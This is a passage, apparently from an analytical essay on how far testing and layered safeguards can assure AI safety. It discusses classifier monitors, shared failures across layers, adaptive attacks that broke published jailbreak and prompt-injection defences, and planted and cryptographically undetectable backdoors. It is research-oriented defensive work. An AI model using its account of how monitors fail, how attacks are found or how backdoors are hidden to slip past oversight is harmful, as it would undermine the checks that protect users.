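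Channel A is too complex for anyone to call it perfect, so engineers claim a failure rate for it, such as one missed deadline in 1,000 hours. Channel B may be simple enough never to miss one, and engineers estimate the probability that this is wrong. Burns and Littlewood show that

failure rate of the system ≤ failure rate of A × probability that B is imperfect

If the probability is one in 1,000, the system misses at most one deadline in a million hours on average.

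Engineers can't multiply two ordinary failure rates in this way. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder to handle than others. If A fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so B is also more likely to fail. But whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing this doesn't help predict when A will fail. The formula then pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

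The figure of one failure in a million hours is an average across systems. Out of 1,000 systems with this evidence, about 999 would never miss a deadline, and the other might miss one every 1,000 hours. The average mostly reflects what the engineers don't know, as it did for the table-based program that Davis and colleagues imagined.

Littlewood began working on the problem because of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the target was for it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The hard-wired backup doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

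Burns and Littlewood think an assessor could reasonably put the chance of a flaw in channel B's timing below one in 1,000, and possibly below one in 10,000. As a warning, they cite a 1994 proof about message timing on a network used in cars. Carmakers verified at least 20 million vehicles with it before others found a mistake in 2007. The mistake could make the results too low, although Burns and Littlewood say it would not have caused missed deadlines. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues raise a further difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*: an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. Someone who finds careless work in A will probably trust B less. Burns and Littlewood reply that, for timing, the two channels can use methods that share no assumptions.

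### Safeguards around an AI model

AI developers make a similar argument when they surround a model with other safeguards because they accept that some harmful requests will get past its training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, which at first covered only biological weapons. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards, so they can detect a jailbreak but can't stop the answer. The company also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets. Organisations that need the blocked material can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic can withdraw if it suspects misuse. AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* reports that these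 protections have continued to evolve.

Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within one to ten days, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A weakness that requires a new kind of defence may take weeks or months to fix. Developers can also suspend accounts, and they can release a model to a small group first so that fewer people can exploit a weakness before the developer learns of it.

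These safeguards don't support a worst-case safety claim, and Anthropic doesn't say they do. It aims to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and says its standard doesn't require safeguards to be 100% effective. Monitoring real use has one clear advantage over testing, because it doesn't depend on a model behaving the same way in tests and after release.

### Clocks and classifiers

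A clock detects every overrun, regardless of what the program does. Burns and Littlewood note that deciding whether a program finished on time is typically much easier than deciding whether its answer is correct. A classifier has to make the harder kind of decision, and Anthropic concedes that no classifier is perfect.

The service described earlier receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it misses 10 harmful requests a day and flags about 51,000 requests, about 98% of them harmless. Blocking one answer does little harm to an innocent user, but suspending every flagged account would be like resetting a healthy processor whenever it runs slightly late. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse, but a vaccine researcher may get them every day, which is one reason to offer exemptions.

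Recovery is also harder. A late task can often run again, and its next correct command replaces the old one, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer that a user has already read. Anthropic replies that the threats it considers most likely require dozens of queries over weeks or months. If so, a fix within ten days would interrupt many attempts before they succeeded. The company admits that someone might instead get a complete plan quickly and carry it out later without the model, and that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Containment therefore achieves more when an attacker needs more help. Anthropic bases its view on consultations with experts, and says that the risk is uncertain and not yet empirically established.

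Adding a monitor also moves the worst-case question to the monitor. Channel B is simple enough to support a strong claim, but Anthropic's classifiers are themselves large language models. The probability that such a classifier is imperfect is practically 1, so the two-channel formula does not guarantee any improvement over the model alone. The classifier may still help a lot, but developers need other evidence to show that. A program that stops an AI agent from opening certain files is much closer to channel B, because its rule is exact.

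### When layers fail together

Supporters of layered safeguards answer that no single layer has to be perfect. If three layers each miss one harmful request in 100, and their failures are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past all three.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that kind of independence on ordinary software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Different programmers had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways in which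 three points can form a straight line.

Burns and Littlewood point out that even in this experiment, taking the majority answer of three versions brought considerable benefits on average. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, so the question of whether extra versions help is topical again. If one model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

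Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the chance that two channels fail together as

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate chances of failure, and the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. He adds that the same considerations apply to a system and its monitor.

The covariance can easily be larger than the product. In the table, 1,000 harmful requests arrive each day and each layer misses 1% of them. In the last column, ten of the requests are hard, and each layer misses 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest.

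| Layers | Failures a day if independent | Failures a day with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 7.3 |

If the layers fail independently, the second and third reduce ten failures a day to one in about three years, but if the same hard requests tend to get past every layer, they prevent fewer than three of the ten. A developer who tested each layer separately would measure the same 1% failure rate in both situations. The last column also assumes that hard requests stay rare. If attackers learn which kind of request gets through and send only that kind, about 729 of the 1,000 requests get past all three layers.

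Developers can make shared failures less likely by giving the layers different information. Littlewood and Rushby mention that nuclear plants use separate protection channels for temperature, pressure and flow. For an AI service, one layer could check the answer, another the account's history, and a third the customer's identity. Disguising a request to get it past a classifier doesn't change the customer's identity. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are more likely to miss the same requests.

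Developers could measure the overlap by sending the same attacks to each layer separately and counting how many get past more than one, much as Knight and Leveson did with their programs. The count would cover only attacks the testers had found.

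## Whether testers can find the worst inputs

A high-water mark is good worst-case evidence only if the worst input that testers found is nearly as bad as the worst one that exists. Timing engineers have this problem too, but nothing in a car selects inputs to make the brakes late. The program receives whatever the wheels and sensors supply, so an input that occurs once in a million runs slows the program only that often.

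An attacker chooses the input. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of ordinary queries that are *x*, and *p*(*x*) its elicitation probability. Then

harm per ordinary query = sum of *q*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) over all queries

harm per query from an attacker = largest *p*(*x*) among the queries the attacker can find

If one query in a trillion elicits harm 90% of the time and no other query ever does, the first figure is about one in a trillion and the second can be as high as 90%.

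Whether an attacker can find that query depends on feedback as well as rarity. A burglar who guesses at a 12-digit combination needs about half a trillion tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, the burglar can find the digits one at a time in at most 120 tries, although the combination is just as rare. Language models and their filters often give similar feedback, such as a partial answer or a confidence score.

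### Image classifiers that seemed robust

Researchers who attack image classifiers can usually compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's scores, and follow it towards a mistake. Some defences seemed strong only because they made the gradient useless to attackers. For example, if a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, even though images that fool the classifier still exist.

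*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that were presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, attacks designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke 13 newer defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks.

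The 13 defences were selected, so they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. But their developers knew them better than anyone and still set high-water marks that were much too low. The gap between the high-water mark and the true worst case isn't always large. For the network that Melis and colleagues trained to allow proofs, certified accuracy was within one percentage point of accuracy under attack.

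### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attacks. For three of them, the rates before and after were:

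| Defence | Approach | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

To cover the later result, MetaSecAlign's developers would have needed to multiply their 2% by 48.

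The other defences did little better. Two that targeted jailbreaks failed on 98% and 100% of requests. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the best let through 71%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't inflate these figures.

These results depend on giving the attacker ample resources. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, and deliberately didn't study how many resources that would take. Their automated attacker also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which a company could keep secret, though secrecy may not help much. The attack on MELON, a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt, succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

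The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person searches better. But the participants' success shows that a bad input existed in every one of these tests, and the automated search failed to find one in nearly a third of them.

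### Safeguards that take longer to break

Some commercial safeguards have held up much better. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a prototype of its classifiers, for which it had offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten questions on a forbidden list. Together, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

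The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and opened it to the public for a week that February. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. The total hours were similar to those in the first test, but the system, the testers and the outcome were different. Within days, it was clear that the first result did not hold for the second system.

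Later rounds went better for the defenders. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks on a redesigned version had found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs also found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing Claude Fable 5.1.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found that jailbreaks take more effort to find. It reported in December 2025 that its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, in another released six months later. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

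This is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks take more effort, which matters for a claim about an attacker with a stated limit on effort. It is weaker evidence that testers are getting close to the best attack. If an expert team needs seven hours, the fastest possible attacker needs at most seven hours and could need far less.

### Attackers improve after the test

The best attack available also changes with time. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They removed the refusals of 22 open models so that they would cooperate as attackers, and used 29 models as targets, including closed models from several companies. Each attacker used up to four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

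The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often. Success against a given target depended mainly on the gap between the two models' scores, and for a typical target the relationship was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.79

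where the log-odds of a proportion *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Some values from this curve are:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 65% |

A developer who tests a 40% model with a 40% attacker records a high-water mark of 31%. When someone releases a 60% attacker, the unchanged model fails on 65% of requests. Developers therefore need to date a high-water mark, and to repeat the tests as attackers improve if they want it to remain valid.

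The second row of the table applies when a developer releases a more capable model and keeps the old red team. The success rate falls from 31% to 10%. The new model is harder for that team to break, but the lower rate gives no assurance against an attacker who has also improved. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become steadily less effective as models overtake them. They treat human capability as fixed in this forecast, which seems wrong for attackers who can use the latest models as tools.

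Four early Llama models were exceptions to the curve. They were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, so a developer can make a model more resistant than the curve predicts. The curve for one family of open models predicted success rates against newer closed models well. But the study covered only four attack methods, and better methods raised success at the same capability gap. MMLU-Pro is also only a rough proxy for skill at attacking. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science questions than on the science and engineering ones, which may mean that persuasion matters.

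Cryptographers come to trust a system when many experts have tried and failed to break it, which is a kind of measured maximum. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. Earlier experts presumably missed them because their search wasn't good enough, and few AI safeguards have faced nearly as much expert scrutiny.

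### Tests with known answers

Testers can measure how well their search works by trying it on systems whose worst case is already known. For example, the two-step program has a WCET of 110 cycles, so a test campaign whose highest measurement is 90 cycles has found only 82% of it. Generators such as GenE build larger programs from pieces of code with a known slowest path, which lets engineers check both measurement campaigns and static tools. On a complex processor, engineers can know the slowest path without knowing the worst starting state, so these tests work best on simple chips.

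*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applied the idea to language models. The researchers had tried two automated attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether the chatbot was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases in which they knew a bad input existed.

They used GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack. For each test, they put up to a million different short passages before a piece of text, one at a time, and recorded the word fragment that the model produced next. Then they picked a fragment that appeared only about once in a million tries and tested whether the attacks could find any passage that produced it. The target fragments were harmless, but that doesn't affect the measurement of how well the attacks search.

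| Method | Same length as the known solution | Ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every candidate | 100% | 100% |
| First attack (ARCA) | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| Second attack (GBDA) | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The better attack missed almost nine out of ten solutions that were known to exist, so its failures against Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. A test that finds no failures is hard to interpret without knowing how often the method finds failures that do exist, but developers seldom publish this rate for their red teams.

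Researchers can only build these tests from failures they know how to produce. None of the GPT-2 cases was much rarer than one in a million, because the researchers couldn't have found a rarer one by trial and error. A search that passes these tests might still miss rarer or stranger inputs.

Planting a failure, such as a backdoor, avoids this limit. A backdoor is a hidden rule, added during training, that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a particular trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants looked for trigger phrases that the organisers had planted in language models. The best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted phrases, roughly what random guesses at similar sentences would have scored. They were much better at finding other inputs that produced the same forbidden outputs. This is encouraging for a tester who needs only one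 example of a failure, but not for a developer who wants to know every way a model can fail.

Recovering the rule becomes easier once testers have examples of the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples. If the training process can learn the hidden rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same process and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way. The argument is convincing within its limits, and experiments on four language models agreed with it. But it assumes the defender already has a representative set of triggers, and red-teamers usually find it hardest to get the first one.

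### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

An attacker who controls more of the training can hide failures better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant failures that no efficient search will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval, and the bank's tests will show nothing wrong.

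One construction uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The trainer adds a check that treats part of each input to the classifier as a message and another part as its signature. The check changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid.

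Someone who inspects the classifier may notice the check, but even with the complete code they can't efficiently find an input that triggers it. The model contains only the public key, so they would have to forge a signature, and failed attempts give no hint of how to get closer. At a common level of security, forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years.

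In the other constructions, the trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set up the network. No efficient test can then tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with full access to the network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that, for a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, such a backdoor would yield a classifier that looks identical to a robust one but can be fooled on every input.

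These results rule out the general claim that a good enough search will always find the worst input. However, they concern a dishonest trainer and don't show that ordinary training produces failures that are equally hard to find. The constructions based on random numbers also apply to networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a modern language model.

### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 matter here

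Each construction depends on an unproven assumption that some problem cannot be solved in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The signature construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect a particular signature scheme, a dishonest trainer can use another. The companies say their findings don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

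A second result refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow the fastest methods for certain logic problems must be. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method for a problem with *n* variables takes time that grows roughly as

2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

apart from constants and smaller factors. With a million variables, base-2 logarithms and every constant set to one, this lowers the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. The method is still far slower than polynomial time, so one-way functions may exist as before.

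The version for cosine networks, one of the simple types, needs more care because it assumes that lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step between two of them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make cryptography more efficient, from unstructured ones, which lack them. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits these patterns. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices.

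Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so their result probably still holds. Some doubt remains because the title of Anthropic's paper, as quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *Now It Can Be Told*, also mentions "integral lattices", and because the cryptographers' review assesses encryption and signatures, not backdoors. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive other attacks from the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and extended them to some unstructured problems. These attacks depend on several stated assumptions and still take longer than polynomial time. If they work, a trainer might need larger numbers to hide a backdoor, but could still hide it.

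The last construction, for ReLU networks, depends on the planted clique problem. The task is to find a group of people in a random network of acquaintances after someone has secretly introduced all the group's members to each other. *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* (2026) notes that a known method solves the standard version in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the method takes about *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, finding the group is feasible in a network of 100 people (about 10¹³ steps) but not in one of 1,000 (about 10³⁰). This backdoor was therefore always weaker than the others at small sizes. Cryptographers still build on the assumption that the problem is hard, most recently in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

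### Evidence that would settle the question

For ordinary failures, developers could learn much more than they do now about the gap between the worst result found and the true worst case. They could plant weaknesses of varying difficulty in copies of a production model, mix these with unaltered copies, and have a red team test them all without knowing which is which. If the team found 95% of the weaknesses, including the hardest, developers would have good grounds for thinking the gap is small for failures of that kind, which they would not have if it found only 11%. The people who plant the weaknesses should work separately from the red team, or the test will mostly contain failures the team already knows how to find.

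A sound safety margin requires a record of attack success rates before and after release, and that record would also help show whether testers can find the worst inputs. Developers could add to it fairly cheaply by running each year's best attackers against their older models. If the highest success rate found against an old model barely rises over several years, the original search probably came close to the true worst case.

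A third source of evidence is the overlap between independent teams. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two red teams find 20 weaknesses each, the same calculation gives

estimated total = 20 × 20 ÷ number found by both

If the teams have 16 weaknesses in common, the estimated total is 25, of which they have already found 24. If they have only two in common, the estimated total is 200. Teams that use similar methods tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low, so a small overlap is more informative than a large one.

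If detection rates were high, later tests did not exceed old maximums, and separate teams kept finding the same few weaknesses, it would be reasonable to treat a measured maximum as close to the real one, at least for the attackers of that time. But none of this testing would find a signature backdoor. Evidence that a model has no such backdoor has to come from its training, such as proof of which code and data the trainer used and that someone else supplied the random numbers.

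## How much a clean test result proves

Even a good search often finds no failures, and developers especially like to cite this kind of clean result. How much a clean result proves depends on how many independent trials were run and how closely they resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean result is very unlikely, so testers can rule out every value of *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

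(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

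The 95% is the chance that the test catches a model that fails on exactly 0.57% of prompts. Such a model would still pass all 520 prompts one time in 20. The rule doesn't give the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

The same calculation applies to the high-water mark. After 1,000 independent runs, engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of runs take longer than the longest one they saw, but they don't know how much longer those runs could take. Suppose they test the two-step program under realistic conditions, in which the sensor fails on one run in a thousand. About 37% of 1,000-run campaigns will never include a failed sensor and will report 90 cycles. At most 0.3% of runs do exceed 90 cycles, but the WCET is still 110.

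### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 apply this kind of arithmetic to aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failing on a 10-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that budgets seldom allow more than ten copies.

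Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

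They allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. They dismiss this case because real-time systems don't work that way, but language models come much closer to it. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and the tests don't have to keep pace with real events. If 10,000 copies each answer one query a second, they answer 864 million queries a day. A day without failures would put the failure rate below about 3.5 per billion queries.

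However, someone has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Butler and Finelli point out that checking outputs can take longer than producing them. A judge model that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would flag about 864,000 a day, so the developer would need an enormous amount of review to get a clean result. If the judge misses real failures, a clean result means little. The queries also have to be independent and typical of real use, which is much harder to achieve than running a large number of them.

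Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer has no prior belief about the program, and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then

chance of running another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion more clean hours needs to have seen a billion already. A common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, is on this scale. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

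The observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the observer wants to conclude from a clean 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, they must more or less believe this before the test begins, so the test adds very little.

A developer's record might justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes that is 90%, far short of what an aircraft needs. They think even this is probably too optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. New AI models usually do, because developers release them for their greater capabilities.

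A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can count the failure-free hours before it only if they are confident that it did no harm. AI developers who adjust a classifier within days of a jailbreak have the same problem with their earlier test results.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of a clean result by how well it separates a dangerous model from an acceptable one. Suppose the dangerous model fails on a share *p* of prompts and the acceptable one on half as many. The likelihood ratio compares their chances of passing all *n* prompts:

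likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

To update their beliefs, testers multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. For 520 prompts and odds that start out even:

| Dangerous model's failure rate | It passes | Acceptable model passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a clean result |
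|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 50% |

A model that rarely fails will pass a test nearly as often as one that never fails, so a pass barely helps testers tell them apart. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

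Testers can turn the formula round to find how many prompts they need. To divide the odds by a factor *k*, they need roughly

*n* ≈ 2 × ln(*k*) ÷ *p*

Kaur gives these sample sizes:

| What a clean result should achieve | *p* = 10⁻² | *p* = 10⁻³ | *p* = 10⁻⁴ | *p* = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the dangerous model under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
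| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, those odds must fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the dangerous rate is 1%, and over 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

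Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the dangerous failure rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 72,000), or divide them by 100 if the rate is below about one in 11,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than that, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

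Jones and colleagues chose to have a language model write 100,000 queries about each dangerous substance. A developer could use more, and ten million would lower the first limit to about one in seven million. The formula is sound for any number of queries, but a model that writes ten million will repeat itself a great deal, so the number of independent trials will be much smaller than ten million.

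A developer can also use a stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures. This raises *p* and reduces the number of prompts needed, but the result then concerns borderline answers, and the developer has to show that they predict catastrophic ones. Forecasts based on elicitation probabilities address the shortage of failures in a similar way.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favor the acceptable model. A model that fails at 1% should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and the acceptable model between two and three, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable model, though weaker evidence than a clean result. The failure still refutes any claim that the model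 can never produce such an answer. Kaur accepts that no number of clean prompts could have proved that claim.

### Prompts that fail together

All these figures assume independent trials. But testers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

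Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Testers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023 on 328 prompts with five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which at least one response was judged worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual responses, however, and the published count shows only that between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad.

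### Why a hundred linked probes are one trial

A skilled red-teamer doesn't work through a fixed list. Each probe depends on how the model answered the last one, so a failure rate per prompt no longer describes the test. Kaur instead treats a whole campaign as one trial and assigns it two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The evidence from *n* independent campaigns that all find nothing is

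evidence in bits = *n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁)]

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one clean campaign gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. This divides the odds by nine, so a 50% probability that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence.

If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.9, a clean campaign gives no evidence. The team breaks nine models in ten whether they are safe or not, so its failure to break this one was probably bad luck. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.85, even five clean campaigns give only 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign in the first example. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real red teams, but they show why a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a red team's failures informative.

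The rules of the campaign affect the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, took about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break a later one. With unlimited time, its experts would probably break both, so the test wouldn't distinguish them. If they had only an hour, they would probably break only the first.

A red-teamer who sends 100 probes, each based on the last, has completed only one trial. If the red-teamer started with the wrong idea about the model's weaknesses, all 100 may fail for that reason. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

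Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests to Claude Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. If every request were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05% per request. If the whole effort was one campaign, the exact formula with *n* = 1 shows only that such a campaign succeeds less than 95% of the time. Ten clean campaigns would lower that limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. If several people worked separately, the true number of trials is more than one but still far below 6,500.

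### A reference model known to be unsafe

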